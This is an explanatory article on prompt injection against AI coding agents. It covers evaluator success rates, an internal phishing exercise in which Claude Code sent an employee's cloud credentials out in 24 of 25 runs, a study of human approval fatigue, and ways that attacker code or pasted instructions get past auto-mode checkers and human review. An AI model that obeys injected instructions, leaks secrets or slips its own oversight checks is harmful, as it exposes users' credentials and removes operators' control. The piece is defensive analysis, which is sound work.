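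In July 2026 Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test complete products. It tried 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex with an automatic reviewer, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

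If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 percent. But the ten tries at each scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4 percent. The attacks were also developed against the older Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't measure how the newer models handle an attacker who has adapted to them. Willison wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem.

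The same test suggests that the models refused most of the attacks themselves. With auto mode and its permission prompts off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts, which leaves almost no attacks for the checker to stop. The automatic reviewer mattered much more for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose failure rate without it was 19.03 percent.

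The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests. Schneier says that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

These rates are little help in judging other products. VentureBeat compared four companies' published safety documents for models current in spring 2026. Anthropic gave injection results for four kinds of agent work and OpenAI for one. Google gave none for Gemini, so a company choosing Antigravity would have had no official refusal rate to consult.

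### When the order comes from the user

Claude Code almost never refused in Anthropic's internal phishing exercise. An employee pasted a stranger's prompt into the agent, and it sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The same request would probably have failed nearly every time if it had come from a web page.

Injection tests measure whether a model follows instructions in a page, file or tool result against the user's wishes. The safeguards therefore depend on comparing what the agent does with what the user wanted. Auto mode's checker, for example, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages the agent has read or the agent's own explanations, so neither can lead it to approve an action. If a page tells Claude to send a password file to an unknown site, the checker finds that the user never requested the transfer, unless the user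 has pasted in the same instruction, which the checker reads as a request.

The employee did not know that the prompt contained instructions for a theft, but the model could not detect this. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing.

The exercise does not cleanly test this explanation, because it used one prompt and Anthropic reports no trial in which a web page delivered the same text. An attack also does not succeed just because it comes from the user. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05 percent of attacks sent directly through chat and 3.77 percent of those hidden in other content. An automated attacker wrote those direct attacks, while the phishing prompt asked for routine work with one harmful step in it, so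 the prompt's ordinary appearance probably mattered as well as its source.

For a defender, the exercise resembles malware more than most prompt injections do. The attacker wrote a fixed procedure, persuaded an employee to start it, and could count on it to run almost every time.

Anthropic has since added a category of actions that auto mode's checker should never approve, even at the user's request. One is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This brings the checker closer to an egress rule, since the source of the order no longer matters. But a model still has to recognise that the action transfers secrets. Anthropic gives no result for the phishing prompt under the new rule.

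### Human approval

Many products ask a person to approve risky actions, but Antigravity's recommended settings let Gemini decide when its plans and commands need review, so a hijacked model also controls whether anyone checks its work. PromptArmor used those settings in its test. It points out that the editor encourages people to run several agents in the background, where nobody is likely to be watching when one goes wrong.

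Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file change, shell command and network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of these requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 percent. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented, so they do object when a question seems worth their attention.

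Anthropic tested that attention with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode's checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published counts give the overlap:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
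| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the checker had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the checker alone. Fatigue accounts for part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an employee with real credentials on the machine. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, a much more careful group could catch twice as many of these commands and still miss most of them. The commands in the study were openly dangerous, whereas a leak through a permitted site can look like routine work.

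Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish the limits on what an agent can access, which the operating system enforces, from the decision about when it must ask permission. Better limits reduce the number of permission requests. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox that let it work freely inside one folder with no network access by default, requests fell by 84 percent. People might read the remaining requests more carefully, but Anthropic doesn't report whether they did.

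### Once the attacker's code runs

Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an August 2026 test by Rehberger led Claude Code to run attacker code in a small sample, including three of five runs of the main version. Rehberger had also found ways to run commands through Antigravity, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. Willison describes a related possible attack in which a software package's setup instructions call for a second package that steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch this, because installing packages is a normal part of programming.

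Once the attacker's program is running, the differences between a hijacked agent and malware no longer help the defender. The attacker no longer has to persuade a model that might refuse. The program makes its own network connections, so limits on which URLs the agent's fetch tool may open don't affect it. It can also keep a command and control connection open after the agent's session ends.

Defenders can then use all their experience with malware, including endpoint software, traffic analysis and reverse engineering. An allowlist that the operating system or network enforces still applies, because it doesn't depend on which program makes the request.

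The company also has to clean up as thoroughly as it would after any malware infection. When an agent leaks a document through its own tools, its transcript can show what was sent. The transcript doesn't record what a separate program sends, so the company has to assume the attacker has every file and key the program could reach, and replace the keys.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) endorses Rehberger's advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox with restricted network access, monitor them, and keep home folders and cloud credentials out of their reach. After the Antigravity test, he had also suggested that any keys a coding agent can see should belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. Using such keys reduces the damage whether the agent sends the key itself or starts a program that does.
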